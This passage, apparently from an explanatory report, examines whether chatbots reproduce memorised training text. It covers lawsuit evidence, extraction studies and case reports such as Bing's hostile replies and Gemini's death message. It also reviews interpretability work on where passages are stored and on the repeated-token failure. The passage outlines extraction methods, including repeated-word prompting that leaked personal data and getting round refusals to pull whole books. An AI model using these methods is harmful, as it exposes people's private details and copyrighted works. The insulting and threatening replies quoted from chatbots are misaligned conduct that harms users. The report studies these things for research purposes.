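A Bloom filter can recognise only the sequences added to it. OpenAI filled its filter with sequences that its own tests had found the model more likely to reproduce, so the filter would not catch a memorised passage that the tests missed. OpenAI describes the filter as a safeguard for copyrighted works, and the company may never have considered adding text such as a rant from an old web forum.

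The obvious way to measure the filter's effect is to look at conversations from before OpenAI introduced it. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March the magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million such conversations. These seem to be the two sets, of 78 million and 10 million, that News Plaintiffs describe. OpenAI had collected the larger set by June 2023.

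The figures for books allow a rough comparison between the two sets of conversations. According to OpenAI, the authors' side found 31 copies in 108 million conversations, which is the sum of the 20 million and the 88 million. If the authors' side searched both sets together, and if its 31 copies include the 14 that OpenAI's expert found, then the older 88 million conversations contained 17 copies. That would be about 0.00002%, which is lower than the 0.00007% in the 20 million.

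If the filter were the main reason copies were rare, we would expect the opposite pattern. The comparison is shaky, because the experts may have counted differently and people may have used ChatGPT differently in its first months. Still, it suggests that copies of these books were already very rare in ordinary use without the filter. One reason may be that few people ask a chatbot to recite a novel, and another may be that the models were trained to refuse such requests.

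### Why 15% and 0.00012% don't conflict

One of these figures is more than 100,000 times the other, but they answer different questions.

| | Aerni and colleagues | OpenAI's search for news articles |
|---|---|---|
| What the percentage counts | Characters in the replies | Conversations |
| What counts as a source | Anything in 10 terabytes of web text | The publishers' articles |
| Where the prompts came from | Writing tasks, checked against logged chats | ChatGPT users |
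| Result | 7 to 15% | 0.00012% |

A 2,000-character reply about how to apply for a job might contain five 60-character phrases that also appear on the web, such as a standard sentence for closing a letter. The overlap rate would be 300 divided by 2,000, or 15%. If none of the phrases comes from the publishers' articles, the reply adds nothing to OpenAI's count. Both figures would be correct even if nearly every ChatGPT conversation looked like this.

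The rates still differ for long matches. Aerni and colleagues found a match of at least 1,000 characters in about one reply in 10,000. OpenAI's 24 copies of news articles were all far shorter than that. If the expert searched the same 95 million replies as for the books, those copies amount to one in 4 million replies, a rate about 400 times lower. But many of the longest matches in Aerni and colleagues' study were code, and others came from sources like Wikipedia, which anyone may copy and which companies have less reason to train their models not to repeat. The study's tasks also made such text more likely, because they included encyclopedia articles, which most people don't ask a chatbot for.

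### Deliberate tests in the lawsuits

The experts on both sides also tried to make OpenAI's models reproduce the works. The table follows OpenAI's account of its opponents' tests on news articles and its own.

| Who ran the test | Prompts | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Prompts about 710 articles | No copies in over 68,000 replies |
| OpenAI's expert | Over 9,400, aimed at 19 articles | On average, 2.3% of the text |
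| The publishers' experts | Over 250 million | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, averaging under 4.4% of each |

The result of zero in 68,000 shows only that the true rate is probably below about one in 23,000, because something that doesn't happen in *n* independent tries has a rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The rate in the logs was far lower than that, so the expert would probably have found nothing even if the model behaved just as it did in the logs.

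Small percentages in the publishers' results can still represent many articles, because the Times alone has about 6 million in the case. If the share for the Times were close to 2.6%, the experts would have got text from more than 150,000 of its articles, though only a little from each. In a 1,000-word article, 4.4% is 44 words.

In one case, the authors' expert got 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones* after more than 5.3 million prompts, most of which contained passages from the books. No model writes that much of an existing novel by luck, so this passage at least must have been stored in the model's weights. OpenAI stresses that the passage is only 0.62% of the novel, which may help its legal argument.

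The models in the case range from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and all are now out of date. The Next Web pointed out that Microsoft began selling access to GPT-6 Astra two days before filing its brief.

### Deliberate tests by outside researchers

Researchers outside the case have extracted much more text from chatbots. In a 2023 study, Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models then behind ChatGPT, as well as the open models. They spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 different passages of training text, the longest over 4,000 characters. The model reproduced training text about 150 times as often once it stopped replying in its usual chat style, for reasons explained in the section on the inside of the network.

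Much of the output was dull, such as code and legal boilerplate, but it also included explicit material, text from dating sites, and writing about guns and war. About 17% of the outputs the researchers checked contained memorised personal information, such as real people's phone numbers and email addresses. So at least one widely used chatbot had private and unpleasant text in its weights and could reproduce it word for word.

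*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, January 2026) measured how much of a book each of four commercial models produced in long, near-verbatim blocks. For the first Harry Potter book, the share was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. The researchers had to get round safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. They set up the test differently for each model, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorised.

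The March 2026 study *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, tested models after fine-tuning, the extra training some companies offer to customers who want a model for a special purpose. After fine-tuning on a writing task with no obvious connection to reciting books, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 reproduced long stretches of copyrighted books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on one author's novels was enough to make a model reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors. The three models also tended to recite the same parts of the same books, which fits the idea that they had learned them from similar text on the web.

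The researchers report that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90% of some books, but that figure calls for caution because it includes matches as short as five words. The longest unbroken copies, some of more than 460 words, are more convincing evidence of memorisation.

All the models in these three studies now have successors. Larger models tend to memorise more, but the companies have also had time to improve their safeguards, so a score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o is weak evidence of how easily the current models would reproduce the same book.

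### What chat training hides

These results make it likely that chat training hides memorised text more than it removes it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights were the same when it behaved like an assistant and when it recited training text 150 times as often. The fine-tuning study did change the models' weights, but the new training data didn't contain the books, so the models can't have learned 460 consecutive words from it. The words must have survived the original chat training, and the extra training made them easier to elicit. This agrees with the theory section's suggestion that chat training mainly affects how a reply begins.

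It is less clear how much memorised text chat training also removes. Testing a base model and the chat model made from it on the same books would show this directly, but companies rarely release the base models of their commercial chatbots. This makes GPT-4.1's 4.0% ambiguous. The model may have memorised little of Harry Potter, chat training may have damaged what it had memorised, or refusals may have stopped the test too early. The results for GPT-4o, an earlier model from the same company, make refusals a plausible explanation but don't rule out the others.

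### Whether the tests resemble normal use

OpenAI told the court that an expert in the case had used "extreme techniques no ordinary user would conceive of", and no ordinary user would send 250 million prompts either. This is a sound argument about frequency, because the share of a book that a determined researcher can recover doesn't indicate how often anyone will see a page of it by accident. The chat logs are much better evidence of that, despite their gaps.

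As with the taxi article, the argument is not evidence that the text is missing from the weights. The line between normal and abnormal use is also less clear than OpenAI's wording suggests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 recited most of a novel with their safeguards in place, businesses fine-tune models every day, and Claude 3 Opus produced the long Wikipedia passage when given an ordinary writing task.

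The low rates are of limited use to someone who has just read a disturbing paragraph in a chat, because neither search measured how often memorised text of that kind appears. The experts in the lawsuit searched for newspaper articles and novels, which OpenAI had trained its models not to reproduce. Aerni and colleagues searched for web text of every kind, but didn't count private or disturbing passages separately. Such passages could be more common in ordinary chats than the Times articles were, or much rarer.

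## Case reports: disturbing chatbot replies and whether they were memorised

Most people know about disturbing chatbot replies from news stories and screenshots. To judge whether the model had memorised such a reply, we need to know what was in the context, whether anyone has found an older text with the same words, and how the company explained the reply. Some of this is usually missing, but the rest can still rule out some explanations.

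### Five possible explanations

| Explanation | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|
| The model recited a memorised passage | An older text contains the same long run of words, and the model returns to them when it starts again from the opening |
| The model wrote new text in a familiar genre | Searches find only stock phrases, and new attempts from the same opening give different words on the same theme |
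| The model continued a role set up by the user | The reply picks up details from the chat, and the tone disappears when the earlier turns do |
| The software had a fault | Many people with unrelated questions get odd replies at the same time, until the company repairs something |
| The chatbot copied retrieved text | The search results contain the words, or the reply includes facts from after the model's training |

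These explanations can overlap. For example, a user might talk a chatbot into playing a film villain, and it might then recite a real speech from the film. Genre and role are especially hard to separate, because the chatbot plays a role set up in the conversation using lines that come from its training text.

Two recent papers support the genre and role explanations. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on stories take on traits of the human characters they resemble, and that a closer resemblance strengthens this effect. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) argues that models also inherit writers' techniques for holding an audience, and that the effect grows as a conversation gets longer. The second paper is weaker evidence because it mostly draws together other people's research.

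### Disturbing text with a known source

In the 2023 study of ChatGPT, Nasr and colleagues showed that people had written the disturbing passages. The explicit and violent passages, and an email signature with a real person's contact details, matched public web text for at least 50 tokens. The researchers also found suspected personal details in their collection of web text for about 86% of the outputs that seemed to contain any. ChatGPT may have invented the rest, or reproduced them from pages outside the collection.

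ChatGPT also produced the whole of Edgar Allan Poe's *The Raven*, which many readers would recognise much more easily than an obscure web page. Several other researchers noticed the same behaviour in August 2023, about a month after Nasr and colleagues, but didn't realise that the model was reproducing training text. Nasr and colleagues say they missed this at first too.

If a user can't get a chatbot to repeat a strange reply, that is weak evidence against memorisation. Over 93% of the memorised passages in the experiment appeared only once. When the researchers later gave the same model all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest passages, it produced the exact ending only 3.5% of the time. A related model that OpenAI hadn't trained for conversation did so 75% of the time.

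### Bing, February 2023

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a group of testers in February 2023. The chatbot called the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien ugly, short and overweight, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023). In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) described the chatbot declaring its love for him.

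Mollman (2023), in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*, reports that Roose admitted trying to push the system out of its comfort zone. *RealHarm* (Lejeune, Liu and colleagues), a collection of publicly reported chatbot failures, reproduces part of the conversation. Roose asked about the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the dark traits that people hide, and the chatbot mostly summarised what it had found on the web. When he then asked it to be as unfiltered as possible, it replied with a speech that included "I'm tired of being a chat mode" and a complaint about the Bing team.

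Some of this wording may have come from the chatbot's hidden instructions, which a user got it to reveal in another transcript in the collection. They gave it the codename Sydney and described it as the "chat mode" of Bing search. An older web page is very unlikely to have contained a speech by a chat mode tired of the Bing team, so at least those lines were probably new. Shorter sentences in the speech, such as "I want to be free", are too common to trace.

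A third transcript shows how readily the chatbot built on a user's suggestions. Someone asked whether it remembered talking to "Kevin", and it replied that they had discussed its feelings, goals, opinions and jokes. The user then asked why it had tried to persuade Kevin to leave his wife. The chatbot said Kevin had called his wife boring and nagging. In Mollman's account, though, the chatbot had tried to convince Roose he was unhappy. The chatbot could have found Roose's article through a search, but it didn't need to, because the user's questions contained the main facts.

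Retrieval may still have provoked some of the hostility. O'Brien's conversation turned hostile after the chatbot began complaining about news coverage of its mistakes. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* lists a report from the same month about Bing's extreme reaction to a news article about itself. A retrieved article could supply the subject of such an argument without containing any of the insults.

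The hostile wording may not have depended entirely on the user. Fortune (2023) reports that months before the launch, an earlier version of the chatbot told a user in India named Gupta that he was "irrelevant and doomed". When he mentioned sharing screenshots, it called this "a futile and desperate attempt". A shared source text could explain the similar tone of the later replies, but training can also give a model a consistent tone without any one passage behind it. The second reply also answered Gupta's threat directly, which a memorised passage would do only by luck.

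Microsoft gave two causes for Bing's disturbing replies in *The new Bing & Edge*. Chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. The company soon limited the length of conversations. The writer Dan Sinker, quoted by Willison (2023), similarly thought that a user who talks to Bing for long enough ends up talking to themselves. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told NPR that the training data seemed to include some dark corners of the internet. That is likely and would explain where the model learned to write insults, but none of these accounts identifies a passage that the model copied.

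### ChatGPT, February 2024

On 20 February 2024, many ChatGPT users started getting nonsense. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) describes replies that switched between languages or contained made-up words. One contained the phrase "glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth". Another recommended a jazz album and then repeated "Happy listening" more than a dozen times. The users had asked ordinary questions about topics such as mattresses, computers and sun-dried tomatoes.

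Some people guessed that OpenAI had raised the sampling temperature. This was reasonable, since a very high temperature also produces incoherent text, and nobody could have told from the screenshots whether the guess was right.

OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) gives the cause. Models handle tokens as numbers, and an update had introduced a bug in the step that chooses those numbers. The model picked slightly wrong ones because some of the small programs that do its calculations gave incorrect results on certain arrangements of graphics chips. OpenAI reported that it identified the problem seven minutes after its first public notice, and that ChatGPT was working normally about seven and a half hours later.

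One user complained that replies started well and then got worse. The bug could explain this, because each wrong token becomes part of the context for the next one. The timing also fits a software fault, since many users were affected at once and the replies recovered after the repair. This is the only one of these cases where the company published a specific technical cause.

### Gemini, November 2024

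Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's Gemini for homework about ageing when it told him that he was "a stain on the universe" and asked him to die. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* reports that he denied provoking it. Some Reddit users suspected a trick, and Google didn't answer specific questions about whether a user could have manipulated Gemini into such a reply. Google said that the message was "non-sensical" and broke its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones.

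Reddy shared the conversation, so the context is unusually well documented. In *Challenges and Solutions for Aging Adults* (Gemini, 2024), he asks for help with essays and pastes in quiz questions, at least seven of which Gemini answers normally. His last message contains two true-or-false questions, a run of blank lines and the word "Listen", which he probably copied from a button on the quiz page. In the visible text, he never asks Gemini to be hostile or to play a role.

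But some of the earlier text is unpleasant. Several questions list kinds of elder abuse, including threats and verbal intimidation, and a pasted essay describes insults and humiliation. The essay's writer also claims that they "cannot personally feel emotions", so a chatbot probably wrote part of it. This material may have made the chatbot slightly more likely to produce a cruel machine's speech to a "human", but it can't have made such a speech very likely, because students must often paste in similar material without getting a death threat.

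The message is 60 words long, enough for the usual 50-token memorisation test, and none of the reports identifies an older text that matches it. The model could have written it without copying one. "Burden on society" and "waste of time and resources" are stock phrases, and five sentences in a row begin "You are a". Once the model has written two or three of these sentences, the next is fairly easy to predict.

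Notebookcheck reports that Gemini offered three drafts of the reply and that two were harmless, so the same context could also lead to an ordinary answer. This doesn't mean the chance of a hostile reply was one in three, because nobody would have heard of the conversation if all three drafts had been harmless. The drafts also don't show whether the hostile one was memorised, since a model can start on a memorised passage by chance in one draft and not in the others. A better test would be to give the model the first sentence, "This is for you, human", many times and see whether it produces the other 55 words.

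In screenshots described by PPC Land, a user objects, "But I don't want to", and Gemini replies that it would be best for everyone if they did. The reply answers the objection, so it looks like Gemini was continuing a role. The screenshots also include the same lines that Reddy saw. Someone had probably opened his shared chat and continued it, which would have put those lines in the context. The lines would be strong evidence of memorisation if Gemini had written them in an unrelated conversation.

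### Phone numbers and a toy bear, 2026

In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reported that a Spanish engineer had received at least eight calls or messages in three months from people looking for pharmacies and other businesses. Gemini and ChatGPT had both given out his number. The source of the error was still under investigation.

Two chatbots from different companies are unlikely to invent the same nine-digit number independently, unless it has an obvious pattern. A common source is more likely, such as a web page that lists the number under the wrong business. Both models could have trained on that page, or both chatbots could have found it in a search. Even if the models had memorised the number, they would be repeating one detail in the wrong place, not reciting a passage.

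The same uncertainty applies to similar reports. Gizmodo (2026) describes an Israeli software developer who got customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number, and says the assumption is that such details come from training data. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) discusses a test in which xAI's chatbot Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 private people. Current addresses suggest retrieval, because a model's weights can't contain a move made after its training, but many people stay at the same address for years, so the addresses could also have been memorised.

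A talking toy bear tested by the BBC gave a reply that is even harder to explain. Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, reports that the bear, sold for children aged three, answered a question about sex with a crisis message about self-harm. Nobody could find out who makes the bear, so outsiders can't easily establish which model it uses or what its hidden instructions contain. A safety filter may have misjudged the question and inserted a standard message, so the model may not have written the reply.

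### What shared replies leave out

People share replies that are funny, frightening or embarrassing. Hardly anyone would share the longest passage that Nasr and colleagues recovered, which was a website's terms of service. We therefore can't tell from shared cases what proportion of memorised text is disturbing. Collections such as *RealHarm* have the same limitation because they draw on public reports.

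A screenshot may also leave out the part of the conversation that explains the reply. In one *RealHarm* excerpt, a user asks Bing, "Are you happy with our conversation?" The chatbot angrily accuses the user of lying and of trying to get at its internal settings, which suggests that something happened before the excerpt begins. Even a complete transcript, like Reddy's, normally omits the hidden instructions.

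No one outside the companies knows how many conversations produced no disturbing replies. Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi told NPR that the Bing incidents were "literally a handful of examples" among about a million testers. But that total counts testers rather than conversations, and testers may not have reported every hostile reply.

Without these rates, the fact that a reply is disturbing says little about whether it was memorised. If *m* is the rate of disturbing replies that are memorised and *n* is the rate of those that are new, then

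share memorised = m / (m + n)

Suppose that one reply in 100 million contains memorised disturbing text. If one in a million contains new disturbing text, about 1% of disturbing replies are memorised. If only one in a billion does, the share is about 91%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

Publicity also makes later searches less reliable. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (Milička and Bednářová, 2026) describes how texts by Bing's Sydney persona spread into the training data of later models, which can now imitate it. Copies of Gemini's message are also widespread online, so a matching text helps to explain the original reply only if it predates the reply. But if a new model produced Gemini's message today without having it in the context, memorisation would be the obvious explanation.

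### How many were memorised

No one has shown that the model recited a memorised passage in any of the five cases. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's nonsense to a software fault, and the best-documented Bing replies include too many details from their own conversations to have been memorised in full. The toy bear's reply can't be assessed without knowing what produced it. The engineer's number probably came from a real page, through either training or a search.

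Gemini's message is more likely to be new text in a familiar genre than a memorised passage, because it uses stock phrases and a repetitive structure. It is still the best remaining candidate for memorisation, since it is long, self-contained and barely related to the question. The lack of a known source is only weak evidence against memorisation, because Google hasn't published Gemini's training text.

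## Evidence from inside the network: stored passages and lost context

In the case reports, each reply could be judged only by its wording, because nobody outside the companies could see what was happening inside the network. With an open model, researchers can read the numbers inside the network at every step, change some of them, and check whether the output changes. They have used this method to look for where a network stores memorised passages, and to explain how a model can stop responding to text still in its context.

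### Layers and attention

The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates it in a series of layers. After the last layer, the latest token's hidden state determines the score of every possible next token.

Each layer has two parts. One is a set of artificial neurons that process each token separately. The other, attention, is the only part that moves information between tokens. A token can receive information from itself and earlier tokens, but not from later ones.

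Several units called attention heads do this side by side. For the current token *i*, a head compares a list of numbers called a query, *q<sub>i</sub>*, with a key, *k<sub>j</sub>*, from each token *j* so far. It turns the results into weights:

a<sub>ij</sub> = exp(q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>j</sub> / √d) / Σ<sub>m ≤ i</sub> exp(q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>m</sub> / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the lists. The head then collects information from all the tokens in proportion to their weights. The weights add up to 1, so more attention to one token leaves less for the rest.

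In the earlier example about the Loire, an attention head processing "it" in "How long is it?" might give most of its weight to "Loire". Suppose "Loire" has a score of 4 (the exponent in the softmax formula) and 20 other tokens each have a score of 0. "Loire" then gets 73% of the attention. If there were 2,000 other tokens with a score of 0, it would get less than 3%.

### Where the network stores a passage

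Researchers disagree about which layers matter most for reciting text. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) notes that some studies implicate the early layers, while another reduced recitation by switching off attention in the last ones. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) proposes that early layers prepare the recall and later layers turn it into output. This is still a hypothesis, but it could reconcile the two findings.

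Eichin and colleagues followed 128 passages through the training of Pythia models and also found the early layers most involved. They stopped the finished model from reciting by changing a small set of influential weights, mostly in those layers. This shows that recitation depends on those weights, but not that the passages are stored there, because changing weights used only to retrieve a passage could also stop recitation.

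*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* provides the best evidence that recall is spread across the network. The researchers trained two copies of a small Pythia model on the same text, except that only one copy saw the passages to be memorised. They then transferred hidden states from that copy to the other while both were running. A transfer at a single place could make the second copy produce the next one or two tokens of a passage it had never seen, but almost never four, so no single place held the whole passage.

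The second copy also predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly without any help. For the rest, the researchers looked at transfers that produced the right token. In most layers, more than half of these still worked when the second copy used its own weights for the next step of the calculation. So recitation seems to rely heavily on the same mechanisms as ordinary writing. A few early layers were exceptions and probably store some of the memorised text. The model had only 160 million parameters, so the proportions could be quite different in a large one.

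In another test, the researchers disrupted the hidden states of a passage's opening words. The model still produced some later tokens correctly, because they depended on nearer text, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one. The model may therefore memorise only some tokens in a passage and predict the rest as it would in any text. This fits the guess in the section on training that the easiest passages to memorise are mostly ordinary prose with a few distinctive details.

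It also helps explain the rare memorised passages in that section. When the researchers read the 6% that seemed to have few copies, they found templates, slightly altered copies of other text, number sequences and combinations of common patterns.

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for circuits, small groups of components that together do one job. They found that the circuits that start a memorised passage can also continue it, but those that only continue it can't start it. Starting a passage and finishing it, which the theory section treated as separate probabilities, may therefore depend on partly different components.

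### Correcting only some of the tokens

If only some tokens depend on memorisation, it should be possible to interfere with those and leave the others alone. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, tried this. They first compared the model with a reference model that knew the same kind of text but had seen the particular passages less. For each token *x<sub>t</sub>* they calculated a signal:

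ω<sub>t</sub> = log p<sub>model</sub>(x<sub>t</sub> | earlier tokens) − log p<sub>reference</sub>(x<sub>t</sub> | earlier tokens)

Take the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Both models give "is" a high probability after "phone number", so the signal for that word is close to zero. Only a model that has memorised the sentence gives the digits a high probability. If it gives a digit a probability of 0.99 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the signal is about 2.3. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the 10% of tokens with the strongest signals accounted for 30 to 89% of the total positive signal.

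From the hidden states at high-signal tokens, they calculated two directions for one layer of the network. The first, *u*, detects states that resemble recitation, and the second, *v*, is the direction of the correction. In the basic version, the software changes a hidden state *h* only if the detector's response is above a threshold ε:

h′ = h − β (u · h) v, if |u · h| > ε

The number β sets the strength. The reference model isn't needed once the directions are known, and the correction adds very little computing.

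The table shows some of the results. The Qwen model had been fine-tuned on these texts, and the records contained made-up customer details. A text counted as recited if the output matched it exactly for 30 to 50 tokens, or if the output contained all three contact and account details from a record.

| Model and text | Recited before | Recited after | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, training text | 89.3% | 7.0% | Perplexity 19.5 → 29.2 |
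| Pythia 2.8B, training text | 52.9% | 6.9% | Perplexity 21.8 → 28.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, answers to maths problems | 88.4% | 24.6% | Maths accuracy 59% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, healthcare documents | 91.3% | 2.7% | Perplexity 1.1 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, records with 3 copies | 77% | 1% | Maths accuracy 61% → 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, records with 8 copies | 100% | 84% | Maths accuracy 60% → 47% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step. An increase from 19.5 to 29.2 is a large loss in prediction quality, and the increase for the healthcare documents would make the model useless for that kind of text. Weaker settings did less harm but left more recitation. The method also did badly on the records with eight copies, which is a drawback because models memorise often-repeated text most.

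The correction wasn't clearly the best option for the larger Pythia model either. In Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, removing selected neurons left the model able to recite 30% of the passages but slightly improved its perplexity, to 18.3.

Some of the suppressed text may also have come out as paraphrase. In a separate test on Pythia 2.8B, a weak correction reduced exact recitation from 53.5% to 24.8%, while the share of outputs close in meaning to the original but not identical rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. The method leaves the weights unchanged, so the recitation returns as soon as someone switches the correction off.

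### Why other abilities suffer

On a set of very small test models, the same method eliminated recitation with almost no loss of accuracy at maths. The kind of text involved may partly explain the difference. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained some small models on 100 children's stories repeated 128 times, and others on stories with strings of random tokens attached. They then tried to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the memorised text. This damaged the models' general ability less when the memorised text was a random string than when it was an ordinary story, because the random strings had little in common with normal language. Experiments with planted codes may therefore make memories look easier to remove than they usually are.

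Ghosal and colleagues had more success by changing the training so that each repeated text had its own set of neurons. Switching off those neurons afterwards removed over half of the model's advantage on the repeated texts, and the model then predicted new text as well as a normally trained one. Because the method has to be applied during training, it doesn't help with a chatbot that already exists.

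Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited the weights of OLMo 2 7B. They measured how much small changes to different combinations of weights affect the model's average loss. They then removed the combinations with the least effect, because those that serve only a few passages hardly change the average. The edited model recited much less training text, but it was also worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. It could still reason logically and answer questions when the facts were in its context. Recalling a capital city and reciting a paragraph apparently depend on some of the same weights, while copying from the context depends on them much less.

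There is also some evidence that recitation can be reduced with less harm to the model's other abilities. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, switched off 396 of the 1,024 attention heads in Pythia 2.8B, choosing heads the model didn't need for a standard test of predicting text. The model could still complete 2,875 of 20,000 memorised passages, and its perplexity on that test improved slightly, from 7.56 to 7.32. Using a different test to choose the heads produced a different set, and removing those also reduced recitation, which again suggests that no small group of heads is responsible.

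However, switching off the same number of heads at random reduced the count to 4,326 while perplexity rose to 18.3. Nearly any damage to the network disrupts exact recitation, because every token must be correct. If a change leaves the correct token ranked first 95% of the time, only about 19% of 32-token endings survive intact (0.95<sup>32</sup>). A large fall in exact recitation is therefore weak evidence that anyone has found where the text is stored, let alone deleted it.

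The network's raw scores support this. In memorised passages, the gap between the top two scores averaged 8.79, which at a temperature of 1 makes the top token about 6,600 times as likely as the runner-up. After the removal, the gap was 3.60, which makes the top token about 37 times as likely. The top token was still much more likely than the runner-up, but not by enough for the model to reproduce all 32 tokens every time.

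*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization* checked this more directly by testing a small model after two methods of removing memorised passages. The model still reproduced 22% of the passages in full when given their original openings, and 56% when the researchers tried many slightly different openings.

### The first token

The second finding is that in many language models, the first token gets far more attention than its meaning warrants, even if it only marks the start of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink. A common explanation is that each head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so when no token is useful to a head, the weight still has to go somewhere, and putting it on the first token adds little information.

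*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens in Llama 2. The first attention layer marks the first token. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to the mark by making that token's hidden state extremely large, and later layers then give it a lot of attention. The researchers also found such neurons in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral.

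The first layer has no direct information about which token comes first. In Llama 2, its heads mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it attends only to itself, and the network uses this to identify it as the first.

### A long run of one word

This method of recognising the beginning fails when one word is repeated enough times, because almost everything a head can attend to is then another copy of the same token. The result is much like that of a token attending only to itself, so the network marks each repeated word as if it were the first token. The hidden states of these words become very large, and later layers attend to them far too much. The model then stops repeating the word and writes something unrelated.

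Yona and colleagues also proved that when any fixed piece of text is followed by more and more copies of one token, the hidden state of the last copy approaches what it would be if that token were the entire text. The earlier text's influence on that state therefore shrinks toward zero.

The proof relies on the dilution in the Loire example. Attention scores can't differ by more than a certain amount, so each token's share shrinks as the text gets longer. For a network with one layer, *k* earlier tokens and *n* copies, the difference between the two hidden states just after the attention step is at most

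2 r k e<sup>δ</sup> / n

where *r* is the largest size of the information collected from any token and δ reflects how unequal the attention scores can be. The layer's neurons then work on the result and can enlarge the difference, but only up to a fixed factor, so doubling the number of copies still halves the limit. The earlier tokens contribute a shrinking share, and the copies all contribute the same thing. The researchers extend the result to networks with any number of layers.

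The theorem covers only endless repetition, but in measurements on Llama 2, the first layer's output approached the predicted one well within the context length the model can handle. The theorem can't be the whole explanation, though, because it applies to every token, and some repeated words didn't produce the effect in Llama 2.

The evidence about the neurons is stronger because the researchers intervened. When they set the neurons' output to zero, the hidden states of both the first token and the repeated words became much smaller. They then designed a narrower correction that holds one neuron at its normal value everywhere except at the first token. They report that this stops the failure, but they give examples rather than a rate. The correction changed three models' scores on five standard tests by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points.

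### The document-boundary hypothesis

None of this explains why the unrelated text would be memorised. Nasr and colleagues, who had seen ChatGPT recite training text after such repetition, suggested a reason in their 2023 paper. During training, developers usually join many unrelated documents into one long sequence, with a special marker at each boundary. The text before a marker doesn't help predict the text after it, so the model learns to ignore the earlier text. Nasr and colleagues suspected that a long repetition has a similar effect, and that the model then writes as if a new, unrelated document had begun.

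They tested part of this on Llama 7B. As a word repeated, one of the internal signals that control attention in the last layer became very similar to the signal at the start-of-text marker. This didn't happen in ordinary generated text. Yona and colleagues describe a mechanism for this resemblance, and their correction shows that the neurons help cause the failure to keep repeating.

The step from there to memorised text is a reasonable inference. Hidden instructions and chat formatting are part of the earlier context, so if they lose their influence, a chat model might write more like a base model. Base models recite some training text even without a true opening, as the tests on open models showed. But they also write plenty of text that isn't memorised, and most of what ChatGPT wrote after the repetition was nonsense or at least not a recognisable copy.

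But the Llama model in which Nasr and colleagues measured the signal did not recite training text, so the signal isn't sufficient for recitation. Yona and colleagues say that the route from attention sinks to leaked training data "remains unclear". Their main example, from Pythia 12B, is a short explanation of 3D printing that they describe as a rephrasing of a web page in the training data. The explanation would fail any test for near-verbatim copying, and almost any introduction to 3D printing would say much the same. They also didn't count memorised passages with and without the correction, a comparison that would connect attention sinks to the leaks.

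In the ChatGPT experiment, some repeated words brought out over 100 times as much memorised text as others, and the text was sometimes related to the word. This also doesn't quite fit the boundary hypothesis, in which the model acts as if it were starting a blank new document. The theorem fits better because it predicts a state like that of a text containing only the repeated word, which still gives the model a hint about the subject.

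### Why a new conversation is different

Starting a new chat also removes the earlier turns, but it restores the hidden instructions and the markers that show who is speaking. The model then has everything it normally relies on to answer as an assistant.

In the repeated-word failure, the old turns and the instructions are all still in the input. They have lost most of their influence on the next token, and the chat format has lost its influence with them. Nothing on the user's screen would show this, apart from the strange output. Neither event changes the weights, but only the internal failure takes away the instructions and format that normally steer a chat model away from reciting memorised text. Starting a new chat would actually end the failure, because it removes the repeated words. (What clearing the history does to more ordinary conversations is a question for the next section.)

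A long conversation doesn't normally cause this failure by itself. Earlier turns may get a smaller share of attention as the conversation grows, but its tokens differ from one another, so they don't all look like the first token.

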